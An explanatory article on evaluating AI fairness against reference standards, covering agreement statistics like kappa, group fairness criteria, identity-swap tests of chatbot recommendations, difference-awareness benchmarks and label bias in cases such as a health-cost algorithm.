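# Agreement with a reference standard as a measure of fairness

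## What an agreement score measures

Agreement with a reference standard is a common test of whether an automated system is fair. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so an evaluator gathers decisions or answers that look trustworthy, runs the system on the same cases and counts the matches.

For example, a company might use software to screen job applications. The vendor tests the software on 1,000 old applications that a hiring panel has already judged. The software reaches the same verdict as the panel on 950 of them, and the vendor tells the company that the software is fair because it matches the panel 95% of the time.

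The company wants to know how fair the screen is, so fairness is the target property. The panel's verdicts are the reference standard, and if the company chose them because it thought the panel favoured no group, they are also a neutral reference. The 95% is an agreement score, which is any number that rises as a system's outputs match the reference more closely. It is also a proxy, because the company uses it in place of the target property.

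Concluding from 95% agreement that the screen is fair requires premises the vendor has not stated. One is that the panel was fair. Another is that the matches reflect the panel's judgement of the applicants, rather than just the fact that panels reject most people. Someone also has to examine the 50 mismatches. If the panel had approved 50 applicants over the age of 55, the screen could reject all of them, match the panel on everyone else, and still score 95%.

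### Construct validity

Social scientists would call fairness a construct, an abstraction like intelligence or socioeconomic status that researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects its construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to adopt these terms and argued that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the measurement used for it.

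Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. A judge that compares two answers and always picks the first would be perfectly reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models on picking the better of two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on a second run (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although the researchers showed it every pair in both orders.

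Jacobs and Wallach break validity into seven aspects, all matters of degree. Most apply easily to the hiring screen. Face validity is whether the result looks plausible, and 95% agreement does. Content validity is whether the measurement covers everything relevant in the construct. Agreement with a panel does badly on this because it leaves out whether the job requirements were reasonable or whether a rejected applicant could appeal. Discriminant validity fails if the score partly reflects something else, such as how many people the panel rejects. To assess predictive validity, the company would look at facts outside the measurement, perhaps how well recruits from different groups later did in the job. Similarly, for hypothesis validity, the score ought to fall if someone deliberately planted a bias in the screen. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the score.

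The remaining aspect, convergent validity, matters most here. A measurement has it when it correlates with already validated measurements of the same construct. An agreement score is essentially a convergent-validity check, so it also needs a validated reference. Without one, the check can produce what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools built on arrest records, but the correlation would hide their shared weakness, which is that police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

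Fairness is harder to measure than height or weight because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct and ask evaluators at least to state which understanding they are measuring. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, turn that request into a procedure. Evaluators write down the harm or benefit at stake, the traits that should not affect who gets it, and the traits that may. For the hiring screen, the benefit might be an interview, which could depend on relevant skill but should not depend on race or age. Truong and colleagues find that designers of fairness tests often go straight to scoring without this step.

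Three published measures of stereotyping illustrate the problem. One counts words that mark a group as unusual, one compares the sentiment of texts about different groups, and one averages emotion ratings that psychologists have given to individual words. Although all three are supposed to measure the same thing, their scales have no common unit, and none has a threshold beyond which a difference is unjustified. A match rate of 95% has the same problem. An evaluator who uses it never has to say which traits may count, because the panel's past habits already determine that.

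### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest agreement score is percent agreement, the number of matching cases divided by the total number of cases. Its main defect is that two raters can match often even when their judgments are unrelated.

Suppose two raters each approve 90% of applicants at random, without reading the applications. Both approve the same person 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both reject the same person 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of cases.

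Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write p for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach, given how often each of them approves. Then

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the two random raters, p and pₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

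The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example closer to how a real screen might behave. Observer A says "yes" to 20 of 100 subjects. Observer B also says "yes" to 20, and Observer C says "no" to everyone. B and C each match A on 80 subjects, but kappa is 0.37 for B and 0 for C.

The same arithmetic applies to the vendor's 95%. Each row below describes 1,000 applications.

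| Panel approves | Screen approves | Both approve | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

In the middle row, the screen misses half of the people the panel wanted, and in the bottom row it rejects everybody. A company that knows only the 95% agreement score cannot tell which screen it has bought.

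On MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, the judge with the highest kappa in Norman and colleagues' study matched the human verdicts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.511. Chance correction probably explains only part of that difference, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.

Kappa also has a defect, because it depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time on both positive and negative cases. If half of the cases are truly positive, their kappa is 0.81, according to a formula derived on the University of York page. If only 5% are positive, it is 0.45. High agreement can thus come with a low kappa when one outcome is very common, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes as kappa's paradox. Raters may put most cases in one class because most cases belong there, and *Interrater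 Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa does not account for that kind of expertise. So a kappa from a pool where the panel approved half the applicants is not comparable with one from a pool where it approved 5%. It makes sense to publish both scores together with the approval rates.

Neither score measures whether the panel was right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing AI judges, points out that agreement statistics measure consistency with another source of labels, while evaluators usually want accuracy against the truth. If the panel was prejudiced, a kappa of 0.90 with it is good evidence that the screen has learned the same prejudice.

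### Fairness criteria with and without a reference

Percent agreement and kappa pool all the applicants, so neither can show that the mismatches fall on one group. Researchers in algorithmic fairness therefore compare groups. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce dozens of proposed criteria to three. Below, A is a person's group, Ŷ is the system's decision (1 for approval), and Y is the label in the reference standard.

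Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). A common relaxation lets one group's rate fall to 80% of another's, which some writers connect with a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. The formula does not include the reference label Y, so an evaluator can check parity without a reference standard.

Separation requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same reference label, which amounts to equal error rates across groups. In the hiring case, the screen must approve the same share of men and women among applicants the panel approved, and the same must hold among applicants the panel rejected.

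Sufficiency requires the label to be independent of group, given the decision. Among the people the screen approved, the panel must have approved the same share of men as of women, and the same must hold among the people the screen rejected.

Separation and sufficiency are only as reliable as the reference labels Y. Suppose the panel approved 60% of the men and 30% of equally qualified women, and the screen copies its decisions exactly. The screen's error rates against the reference are zero for both groups, so separation holds. Every approval matches a panel approval, so sufficiency also holds, and only statistical parity fails. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls separation and sufficiency "conservative" criteria because a system that reproduces the labels perfectly always satisfies them, even if the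 labels are biased.

Specialists know this but seldom act on it. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, that popular criteria of this sort "assume that measured labels constitute ground truth". They add that papers often concede that the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that separation uses the label as a stand-in for merit. They suggest that if no adequate label exists, the right response may be to stop using machine learning for that decision.

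Grazioso and colleagues recommend statistical parity where labels are missing or untrustworthy, but it can miss unfair treatment because it ignores Y. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Parity holds, yet the carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group acquires a bad record. In medicine, parity can be plainly the wrong goal, since a disease may really be more common in one sex and doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for their own sake.

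An evaluator generally cannot require all three criteria at once. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of comparable white defendants, a failure of separation. The developer answered that its scores were equally predictive for both groups, which is roughly sufficiency. When rates of recorded reoffending differ between groups, an imperfect predictor generally cannot satisfy both criteria. Jacobs and Wallach interpret the dispute as a disagreement about values that both sides argued in statistical terms. Both sides relied on comparisons with the same kind of official record.

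### Where references come from

Evaluators get their references from four main sources, and have to take something different on trust with each.

Recorded outcomes, such as a court's arrest records, a hospital's bills or a bank's repayment records, look like the most objective reference standard. An evaluator who uses them assumes that they are an equally good proxy for what is being studied in every group.

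Human decisions are the reference in content moderation, as in the hiring case. Bakalar and colleagues discuss a platform where people label posts as bullying or acceptable. The platform uses these labels to remove posts and train its software. Bakalar and colleagues adapt signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to test whether labellers apply a stricter threshold to some groups' posts. The method requires a second, more accurate reference to compare the labels with.

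Experts or developers can also write model answers. A developer might draft the reply it considers even-handed for each of several hundred political questions, then score a chatbot by how closely its replies match the drafts. The psychologists' word ratings in the stereotyping measure are a similar reference, but for single words. Truong and colleagues object that such ratings ignore context, so a sad story may count against a system even when sadness is appropriate. An evaluator who uses model answers relies on their author's judgement, including judgements the author made without noticing.

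The last source is the system's own output with identity removed. The evaluator asks a question without saying who is asking, asks it again with the person's race or religion included, and compares the answers. This doesn't require an outsider to define the right answer, but it assumes that the answer without an identity is an acceptable baseline and that identity should make no difference. The second assumption can fail. For example, one measure that Truong and colleagues examine swaps details such as occupation and counts any difference in sentiment as bias, though a person's occupation may be a fair reason for a different reply.

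### Misspecification and gaming

An agreement score can improve while the result gets worse, even if nobody cheats, when the metric does not match the target property. This mismatch is called metric misspecification. For example, American health systems use predictive models to choose patients for programmes of extra care, and many of these models rank patients by expected cost, on the assumption that the costliest patients need the most care. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Jacobs and Wallach report that, as a result, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. The developers had not manipulated anything, and predicting costs more accurately would not have removed this difference.

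Gaming means deliberately raising the score without improving the target property. Many American school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, and used the ratings to allocate resources and decide who keeps their job. Schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers by teaching to the test. Teaching to the test is less clearly gaming, since a teacher who drills pupils for an exam may sincerely think it helps them.

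In the hiring case, a vendor who honestly trains the screen on the panel's verdicts, and so reproduces any flaws in them, has a misspecification problem. A vendor who finds out which 1,000 applications the company will check, and stores the panel's answers to those, is gaming the score. The audit set is the set of cases on which an outside examiner compares the system with the reference. Keeping it secret helps prevent gaming but does not fix misspecification.

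The two problems are still connected. If improving the target property were the only way to raise the score, nobody could game it without falsifying the figures. Teachers can raise test results by drilling for the exam because test results are not the same as good teaching, and the difference tends to grow once jobs depend on the results. This pattern is called Goodhart's law.

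## Comparing answers with and without a stated identity

Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a list of songs, has no single correct answer, so a chatbot's own output when no identity is stated is a suitable reference standard.

In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into FaiRLLM, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot recommends music and films fairly. Later researchers have reused its scores for news and job recommendations.

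### How FaiRLLM computes its scores

The benchmark starts with a neutral prompt, in which a user says they are a fan of a particular singer or film director and asks for a list of titles. Zhang and colleagues used 500 popular singers and 500 directors. They then added an identity to the prompt, so that "a fan" became "a female fan" or "an African fan", and collected a second list. The identities covered eight attributes: age, gender, race, religion, country, continent, occupation and physique. ChatGPT produced 20 titles each time, with its randomness settings at zero so that others could reproduce the lists.

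The next step is to measure how much each identity's list overlaps with the neutral list. Jaccard similarity is the number of titles that appear in both lists, divided by the number of different titles in the two lists together. For two lists of 20 with s titles in common,

J = s / (40 − s)

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Averaging J over all the singers or directors gives one figure for each group a, written Sim(a). Two scores then summarise how far the groups' averages differ:

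SNSR = max Sim(a) − min Sim(a)

SNSV = √[ (1/n) Σ (Sim(a) − m)² ]

Here n is the number of groups and m is the mean of their Sim(a) values. SNSR (sensitive-to-neutral similarity range) is the difference in Sim(a) between the group whose lists most resemble the neutral ones and the group whose lists least resemble them. SNSV is the standard deviation of Sim(a) across groups, although the V stands for "variance". Higher values of either are supposed to indicate more unfairness.

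ChatGPT's film recommendations varied most with the user's country. Average similarity to the neutral list ranged from 0.38 for one country to 0.57 for another, or roughly 11 to 15 shared films out of 20. The difference between these averages, 0.19, is SNSR. For gender, SNSR was 0.09 in films and 0.02 in music.

Among continents, "African" had the lowest similarity to the neutral list. Misspellings such as "Afrian" also produced lists further from the neutral one, and "African" and "Asian" remained below "American" when the researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one wording. Zhang and colleagues call the groups with low similarity "disadvantaged", but the similarities alone cannot establish that, because a Nigerian user might prefer the changed list.

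### What a low score can hide

Suppose a system recommends 20 songs to men, 20 to women and 20 to users who state no gender. With only two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR, so the table leaves it out.

| Songs shared with the neutral list: men | Women | Similarity: men | Women | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
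| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, stating a gender replaces every song, but SNSR is 0 and the system looks perfectly fair. In the second row, men get the neutral list and women get 18 of its 20 songs. SNSR rises to 0.18, so the system looks less fair even though stating a gender changes almost nothing.

Men and women are two songs apart in both the second and third rows, but the third row's SNSR is less than a third of the second's. This is because each additional shared song raises Jaccard similarity more when the lists already overlap heavily. A system whose lists change a lot when an identity is stated will therefore tend to have a low SNSR, even if the groups fare differently.

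The fourth row also looks fair, even though the men's and women's lists could have no songs in common if each contains a different half of the neutral songs. SNSR can't detect this because it never compares the two lists with each other.

Publishing the average similarity next to SNSR could fix the problem in the first row, but not the one in the last row, where the similarity is also perfect. A system can get this result by recommending the same 20 songs to everybody, including people who dislike all of them.

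FaiRLLM's results show the first problem in a mild form. For films, similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.41 across religions and from 0.38 to 0.57 across countries. Mentioning any religion changed the list about as much as mentioning the country with the lowest similarity. But SNSR is 0.07 for religion and 0.19 for country, so ChatGPT appears almost three times as fair on religion.

Averaging can also hide differences. If women's lists are closer to the neutral list for half of the singers and men's lists are closer for the other half, the two gaps cancel before SNSR is calculated.

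Newer scores have the same weakness. *FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to personality traits and adds a score equal to 1 minus the average distance between each similarity and the mean similarity. If no personality's list shares anything with the neutral list, every similarity equals the mean of 0, and the system gets a perfect 1.

### Two readings of the neutral list

Zhang and colleagues define fairness as the absence of favouritism when the system does not know who the user is. Some people prefer not to disclose their race or religion, and a chatbot's default list may suit some groups better than others. On this reading, the evaluator is testing the neutral list. A group whose own list resembles the default gets roughly what it wants without disclosing anything, while other groups have to state their identity. Even the first row of the table makes some sense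 on this reading, because a default that suits no group does not favour any of them.

This reading assumes that the "female fan" list is a good guide to what female fans want. If the list is a stereotype, women lose nothing when the default differs from it. The gaps in similarity suggest that the default leans towards certain groups, but they do not show whose tastes it reflects.

Others treat the neutral list as unbiased and count departures from it as the problem. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2025) calls it "the model's unbiased recommendations". But if the default already reflects the tastes of young American men, a system that treats every user as a young American man would get a perfect score. The comparison doesn't show whether the neutral list favours a group, so an evaluator who wants to use it as a baseline needs separate evidence that it favours none.

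### Instructing a model to be fair

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) encountered the case described in the first row of the table. They had three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) recommend news and jobs for 300 users in each dataset. Every prompt listed ten articles or jobs from a user's history and asked for five suggestions. The neutral version referred to "this user". Other versions hinted at gender with a pronoun ("her", "him" or "them") or at age with a role such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

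For age on news, SNSR based on Jaccard similarity was between 0.000 and 0.011 for every combination of model and prompt. Rotar and colleagues explain that the similarities themselves were near zero because mentioning any role replaced nearly all the headlines. Pronouns changed the lists less, but SNSR for gender on news was much higher, between 0.04 and 0.27. Rotar and colleagues conclude from these scores that the models were more sensitive to gender than to age, even though they explain a few lines earlier why the age scores are misleading.

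Part of the problem is that the models wrote their own headlines, so two lists could cover the same subjects in different words and have no headlines in common. Rotar and colleagues recommend BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings rather than exact wording. With BERTScore, SNSR for age on news was between 0.01 and 0.10, still mostly below the figures for gender.

They also checked whether the suggestions matched the categories of articles that each user had clicked on, which better shows who lost out. With the plain prompt, Gemma scored 0.60 for "this user" and between 0.58 and 0.60 for the six age-related roles. Mistral scored 0.58 for "this user" but only 0.46 to 0.52 for the roles. SNSR for age was nearly the same for both models, at 0.000 for Gemma and 0.002 for Mistral, even though Gemma served people about equally well with or without a role and Mistral did noticeably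 worse when the prompt mentioned one.

The study mainly tested whether users could make a model fairer by asking. The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. One told the model it was an unbiased recommender, one asked it to reflect on potential biases, and one named the attribute it should not be biased about. The best result was for age in job recommendations, where asking Llama to reflect cut SNSV by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054.

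A smaller spread could mean that every group's list moved closer to the neutral list, or that they all moved equally far from it, so the 74% figure is hard to interpret without the similarity scores. On news, the same instruction halved Llama's SNSR for gender, but the match with users' real interests fell from 0.61 to 0.46. It seems strange to call that an improvement in fairness, unless one thinks a smaller gap between groups justifies worse recommendations for everybody.

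Some instructions also caused overcorrection. Rotar and colleagues counted male and female words in the recommended headlines. When the prompt asked the models to be fair about gender specifically and referred to the user as "her", they recommended a disproportionate number of stories about women, such as women's sports and achievements. The lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. The users' reading history was the same in every version, so the instruction to avoid gender bias had increased the pronoun's effect on the recommendations.

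### Adding what users like

Deldjoo and Di Noia object that a changed list may just be better personalisation. Their framework, CFaiRLLM, writes the prompt from a person's earlier ratings and keeps the later ones as a test of what that person enjoys. Before comparing the neutral list with the identity list, it deletes every title the person did not go on to like. It then computes Jaccard similarity, SNSR and SNSV on the remaining titles.

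The CFaiRLLM paper gives the example of a user who likes comedy and action films. When the prompt adds that she is a teenage girl, the new list closely resembles the neutral one, so FaiRLLM would report little unfairness. But the neutral list contained two of her recorded favourites and the new one contains none. CFaiRLLM detects that loss, and it ignores changes among films that aren't her favourites, which FaiRLLM would count against the system.

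This removes the assumption that every change is a harm, but several of the older problems remain. A system that gives everybody the same list still scores perfectly, as long as the list contains something the user likes, because identical lists remain identical after filtering. The measure also can't distinguish a gain from a loss. If the neutral list has two films the user likes and the identity list has those two plus two more, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the neutral list has four such films and the identity list keeps only two of them. If each list has two films the user likes but none in common, the similarity is 0, although the user has done equally well.

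SNSR still measures only the spread in similarity scores, and after filtering the scores are so low that there is little room for a spread. Deldjoo and Di Noia tested OpenAI models on about 150 users each from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and LastFM, a record of what people listened to. None of the filtered Jaccard similarities they report for films exceeds 0.11. They find that SNSR is usually lower after filtering and take this as a sign that the recommendations are fairer than they would appear under FaiRLLM.

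The similarities for men and women make that doubtful. With prompts built from each person's top-rated films, the similarity was 0.68 for men and 0.61 for women before filtering, and 0.07 and 0.05 afterwards. SNSR fell from 0.064 to 0.015, but women's similarity went from 9% lower than men's to 22% lower. The wider relative gap could be noise because so few films survived the filter, but it is not evidence of greater fairness.

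The gaps were usually widest when a prompt combined age and sex, as in "young adult female". Deldjoo and Di Noia suggest that extra demographic detail gives a model more stereotypes to work with. That is plausible, but the range across the six combined groups would tend to be wider than the range across two sexes even by chance.

A simpler approach would be to count how many liked titles each group gets with and without the stated identity. This would show which groups gained or lost, provided the record of what people liked is equally good for every group.

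### Questions whose answer depends on the group

Answers should sometimes differ between groups, although the methods so far treat a difference as a warning sign. The American draft has applied only to men, so a man and a woman who ask whether they could be drafted need different replies.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the opposite ideal, that a fair model treats all groups alike. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, 2,000 for each of eight scenarios. The groups differ in a relevant way in only half of the questions. The possible answers are the first group, the second group, or no difference between them.

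Four of the scenarios are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend on facts about the world. In one, a shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to choose whether the shop might refuse to allow a baseball cap or a hijab at an interview. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion, so the answer is the cap. In other questions, the model has to pick which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country, or which group is overrepresented in an occupation.

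The other four scenarios are normative, so the answers depend on values. One is about which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, and another is about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A third is about whether to make extra efforts to bring Black or white Americans into a particular occupation. The reference answer favours Black Americans where they are underrepresented.

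Wang and colleagues think evaluators should keep descriptive and normative tests apart. Evaluators can show that a model got a descriptive question wrong, but someone who opposes affirmative action could reject the reference answers in that scenario without making a factual mistake. Wang and colleagues accept this, so they ask evaluators to state the values behind normative tests, let users choose which scenarios to apply, and advise against averaging across them. Evaluators who compare a chatbot's answers to paired political prompts face a similar difficulty.

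The study has two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the groups differ and the model picks the right one, and let N be the number of all questions on which they differ. Let W be the number of questions on which the groups do not differ but the model picks one anyway. Then

DiffAware = A / N

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

DiffAware falls when a model misses real differences, and CtxtAware falls when it reports differences that don't exist. A model that always answered "no difference" would get a DiffAware of 0, though it would get a perfect score on a test that rewards identical treatment. A model that always picked a group, and picked correctly whenever there was a difference, would get a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5, because equal treatment is correct for half of the questions.

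Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models that did better on a general knowledge test had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware, so greater capability did not seem to solve the problem.

Attempts to reduce bias often backfired. The researchers added four debiasing prompts from earlier studies to the questions and tested them on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the normative questions but also on the factual ones. For example, a model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in some occupation, but answer that neither sex is once it is instructed to be fair. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the instruction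 made models more willing to grant a claim to one group instead of denying it to both.

Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite effect, raising DiffAware and lowering CtxtAware. It is fairly easy to change how much a model differentiates, but much harder to get it to differentiate in the right places.

### Substituting an easier question

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues offered a different explanation for these failures in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. The paper shares no authors with the earlier studies, despite the surnames. It argues that models can often recognise relevant differences but substitute an easier question, whether the answer treats everyone the same, for the harder one of whether the groups differ in a way that matters here and what follows if they do. Psychologists have described similar substitutions in people.

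To test this, Zhang and colleagues split the task into two steps. They first gave the model two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls and asked which applies, with "liberty" as the answer for equal treatment and "difference" for unequal treatment. They then asked the original question. They tried this on Wang and colleagues' four normative scenarios with ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared this method with asking the question directly, asking the model to reconsider, supplying the principles without asking which applies, and giving two worked examples.

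The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and scenario, but it also made models differentiate more often where they should not have. The table gives average scores across the ten models.

| Scenario | DiffAware: direct | Two-step | Accuracy on all questions: direct | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
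| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

The models improved in the first two scenarios. But in the affirmative-action scenario, DiffAware rose by 28 points while overall accuracy did not change. Half of the questions in that scenario call for equal treatment, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by about as much, from roughly 53% to 25%.

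The first step explains why, since eight of the ten models answered "difference" to at least 96% of the affirmative-action questions, although that was the right answer to only half of them. The overall accuracy of all eight was between 49% and 55%, about what a model would get by always favouring the underrepresented group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the shortcut moved from the second step to the first. The labels may be partly responsible, because Rawls's difference principle is about helping the least advantaged, and a question about recruiting Black Americans sounds relevant to it whatever the employment figures are.

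The same scenario complicates the finding that debiasing backfires. Asking models to reconsider their answers lowered their average DiffAware score on affirmative action from 57% to 41%, much as Wang and colleagues would predict. But overall accuracy rose from 55% to 57%, because the models stopped favouring a group in many cases where equal treatment was the reference answer.

For their second line of evidence, Zhang and colleagues gave seven open models the right or wrong label for the same question and looked for the artificial neurons whose activity changed most. Switching off the neurons associated with "difference" lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on questions where the groups differ. Switching off those associated with equality lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the equal-treatment questions. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in either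 case. When the models answered directly, the equality neurons were more active than the difference neurons on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. The equality neurons were also somewhat fewer and more often active together, which the researchers think would make equality the more accessible response.

This is reasonable evidence that the models represent the two principles separately and that many lean towards equality, but weaker evidence that substitution explains the errors. In the two scenarios about harm, giving the models the wrong label in the first step often made little difference to the final answer. If the improvement came from deciding whether groups differ, a wrong decision should have made the answers worse. The second step also includes the instruction to "exercise your own judgment", which is missing from the other prompts and could account for some of the improvement.

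The models' direct answers fit the theory better on some tasks than on others. On harmful phrases, Qwen2.5 7B identified only 8% of the real differences and almost never reported one where none existed, which looks very much like a default to equal treatment. On affirmative action, it picked the right group in 87% of the cases where it should have picked one, but it also picked a group in about 85% of the cases where it should not have, so there it seems to have defaulted to unequal treatment.

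Missing knowledge is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive scenarios because a model might fail them if it lacks the relevant facts. But answering the affirmative-action questions also requires factual knowledge, such as that Black Americans are underrepresented among university and college teachers but not among sewing machine operators.

### The case for identical treatment

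There are good reasons to make identical treatment the default, even though it is sometimes wrong. In many decisions, the request already contains the relevant information. Rotar and colleagues' models had ten articles from each person's reading history, and it's hard to see what a pronoun could add except a stereotype. Deldjoo and Di Noia describe a fan of action films who mentions that she is a middle-aged woman and is recommended *Eat Pray Love*. A rule against changing her recommendations based on her identity would have served her better than an attempt to be sensitive to it.

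Exceptions also require somebody to decide when a difference matters, and the affirmative-action results suggest that current models are bad at this. An evaluator who rewards models for treating groups differently may mostly get more different treatment, including where it is unjustified. This can be a serious mistake because, as Wang and colleagues recognise, treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make differences between groups seem natural and fixed.

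Finally, outsiders can check for identical treatment by swapping the identity and comparing the answers, even if they agree on nothing else. People who disagree about affirmative action can still agree on whether two applicants with the same record got the same decision. Wang and colleagues think this convenience has made the approach too influential. They also note that American law has been moving toward identical treatment since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, although they do not think the ruling necessarily prohibits algorithms that take group differences into account.

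These arguments are strongest for loans, jobs and similar decisions, where the file should contain the relevant information and a mistaken exception does real damage. They are much weaker for questions of fact. If a man and a woman each ask whether they could be drafted, giving them the same answer would misinform one of them.

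## When the reference carries the bias

A reference standard made up of past decisions may itself be unfair. If a hiring panel overlooked good applicants from one group more often than from another, its verdicts have label bias, which means that errors in the reference labels fall more heavily on one group. An evaluator who scores systems by agreement with those verdicts can favor the less fair system.

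### A worked example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B applied for a job, and 50 in each group were qualified. The panel accepted all 50 qualified people in group A but only 30 of the 50 in group B, and it rejected every unqualified applicant. The company compares three screens with the panel's verdicts. All three accept exactly the 50 qualified people in group A, so they differ only in how they treat group B.

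| Screen | Accepted in B | Agreement with panel in B | Apparent false positive rate in B | Qualified people in B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel | 30 | 100% | 0% | 20 of 50 |
| Accepts every qualified person | 50 | 80% | 29% | 0 of 50 |
| Harsher than the panel | 10 | 80% | 0% | 40 of 50 |

Among people the panel rejected, the apparent false positive rate is the share the screen accepts. The panel rejected 70 people in group B, including 20 who were qualified. The second screen accepts those 20, so its rate for group B is 20/70, or 29%, compared with 0% for group A.

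The first screen agrees with the panel on everyone and has the same measured error rates in both groups, so it looks perfectly fair while rejecting 40% of the qualified people in group B. The second screen makes no mistakes, but both measures rank it below the first because it agrees with the panel less often and seems to accept many unqualified people from one group.

The third screen rejects four in five of the qualified people in group B but has the same agreement score as the fair screen. An evaluator who compared error rates would object to the third screen because it rejects 20 of the 30 people in group B whom the panel accepted, but would also object to the fair one.

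Statistical parity, which compares acceptance rates and ignores the labels, gets this example right only because the two groups contain the same number of qualified people. If only 30 people in group B had been qualified, an unbiased panel could have reached the same verdicts, and the screen that copied it would have been the fair one. An evaluator who has only the verdicts cannot tell which situation is the real one.

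### The health-cost algorithm

Researchers found the problem with ranking patients by predicted cost because they could compare the scores with a second measurement. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a widely used commercial algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

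Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score went on to have similar costs, so an evaluator who used cost as the reference would have found little wrong.

The researchers also had medical records, which let them compare the health of patients with the same score. A score R is unbiased with respect to an outcome Y, in their sense, if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average. The score failed this test when the outcome was the number of active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

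The algorithm had learned a real pattern in spending. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their costs were only 12% higher. They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits, which may reflect worse access to ordinary care.

To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

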